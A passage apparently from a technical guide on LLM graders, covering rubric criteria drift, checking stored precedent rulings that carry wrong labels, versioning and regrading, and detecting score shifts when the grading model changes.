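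The study was small, and each session lasted at most 75 minutes, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because people were adapting their criteria to the particular results they saw. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising new questions, and to teachers who revise a rubric as they see common errors and then regrade.

Criteria also drifted in a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024). Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading a model's answer. The criteria from the three sources became more alike because they all came to describe features of the answer.

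Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way may fit a flawed answer too closely. The risk seems greatest when models write the criteria. Experts added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users added them in response to gaps, but the models did not add criteria for either reason.

Drift can also make a rubric longer and more detailed. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), people refining criteria for a model grader most often made the definitions more specific. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool built around criteria drift, notes that rules become more complex as the work becomes more varied, because they must cover more edge cases.

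Changing a rubric's requirement from "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage. To tell which has happened, an expert can write the first criteria before seeing any output, then grade about 20 varied items, preferably from several models, and give a reason for every change. The builder then locks the rubric and regrades the early items with it.

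### Re-checking stored rulings

Correcting the rubric doesn't correct the rulings already in the store. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model could fix wrong labels by re-deciding each retrieved case from its facts alone before another call used it as a precedent. Their store held 468 cases under invented refund and insurance policies. They reversed up to half of the labels, then had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 34 borderline requests, each with the top three cases from a keyword search.

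The table shows how many percentage points decisions moved toward the wrong labels when 25% of the labels were wrong. In the last column, the wrong labels were on the cases that the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw or did | Wrong at random | Wrong where the search looks most |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored labels, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
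| Stored labels, with a majority vote of four decisions | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Labels re-decided by a model (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

Re-deciding the cases removed most of the effect, while the majority vote removed none of it, because every vote relied on the same wrong labels. The rank of the wrong labels mattered more than their number. Reversing the top-ranked 10% of labels moved decisions by 53.3 points, while reversing a random half of the store moved them by 30.1 points.

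These figures come from an analysis that Yao and colleagues added to their plan. The planned measure also counted the effect of the checking model's own mistakes. On that measure, with 25% of labels wrong at random, the stored labels shifted decisions by 15.7 points and the re-decided labels by 7.8 to 10.8. Re-deciding therefore reduced the shift by 31% to 50%, short of the planned 70%, and the intervals include no reduction.

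The checking model makes mistakes even when every stored label is right. With a clean store, decisions based on re-decided labels differed from a decision based on the stored labels 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the decision was repeated with the stored labels. The difference was clear for only one of the four versions, but the result is still a reason not to let a model overwrite a store that is mostly correct. DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the original labels, which may make it look like a better checker than it would be elsewhere.

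Re-deciding is safer when used to flag past rulings for review. A model can re-decide every ruling once, outside the grading process, and an expert can review the ones where its decision differs from the stored label. This won't find a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake as the person who recorded it.

### Versions, withdrawals and regrading

To correct a standard later, the builder needs a record of how the grader reached each grade. The record should identify the grading model, the prompt, the version of the rubric, and any references, examples and rulings in the prompt. Each stored ruling also needs a date, the version of the policy it applies, and a status such as "in force" or "withdrawn". If the rubric is locked, every change to it creates a new version.

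Suppose the manager discovers that the scarf ruling was wrongly labeled "fail". The manager marks the ruling as withdrawn, and the search stops returning it. The shop keeps it in an archive so that a program can list every reply graded with it, and the grader then grades those replies again. If the shop had stored any of the faulty verdicts as new rulings, it must also trace and regrade the replies that relied on them. The shop can add a corrected ruling under a new date.

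Unlike the correction of a mistake, a change of policy should not affect earlier grades. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days on 1 June, an agent that refused a day-40 refund in May followed the policy in force, so its grade should stand. But if a benchmark's rubric changes, the builder should regrade every model's answers under the new version so that the models can still be compared.

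Regrading can also expose a fault in the grading procedure. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the grader updated its assessment after each turn of the exam. When the same model later regraded the whole transcripts, its grades matched the originals only about a third of the time, while two regradings by different models matched each other 65% of the time. The original grader had apparently given the top grade too often because it gave students too much credit for points that detailed follow-up questions had drawn out.

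### A fixed test set

The grading model may change even if the builder changes nothing. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. The largest shift was a drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school that made that switch would have seen its pupils' scores fall sharply even if their writing hadn't changed. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, since one of the 12 models in the study became unavailable partway through.

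A builder can detect such shifts by having both models grade a fixed set of test essays. Twenty essays would reveal each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100. If people have scored the test essays, the builder can also adjust for a harsher grader. For the harshest of the cheap models, adjusting with 100 essays cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But the adjusted grader wrongly passed 16%, so an average correction can't make individual verdicts reliable.

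*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows why an average isn't enough. It compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models on proposals for machine-learning research. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different under the newer version. Some of this was ordinary noise, but the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

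They propose about 200 test calls before a change of model, with a different response to each kind of problem:

| What the test shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new model gives nearly everything the same score | Don't use it |
| It ranks items differently, by more than rerun noise explains | Regrade the old items or keep the old model |
| It is only harsher or more lenient | Adjust its scores |

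Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for this test after seeing much of their data, so the test needs more trials. They also found that one model's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the test items but only 0.11 on the wider pool, so test items should resemble the work the grader normally sees.

When scores fall, the same set helps show whether the work or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Since those items never change, only a change in the grader can widen the gap between its scores and the labels. In simulated monitoring, this method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with a new model version and in 110 of 120 with a stricter prompt. The statistical test has to allow for constant checking, because an ordinary test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm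 in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

The test items must not appear in the store of rulings or among the scored examples. Their content should stay fixed, but their labels must change when the standard does. When the shop changes its policy to 45 days, an expert should relabel the affected items and keep the old labels with the old version of the standard. Otherwise the grader would be marked wrong for applying the new policy correctly.
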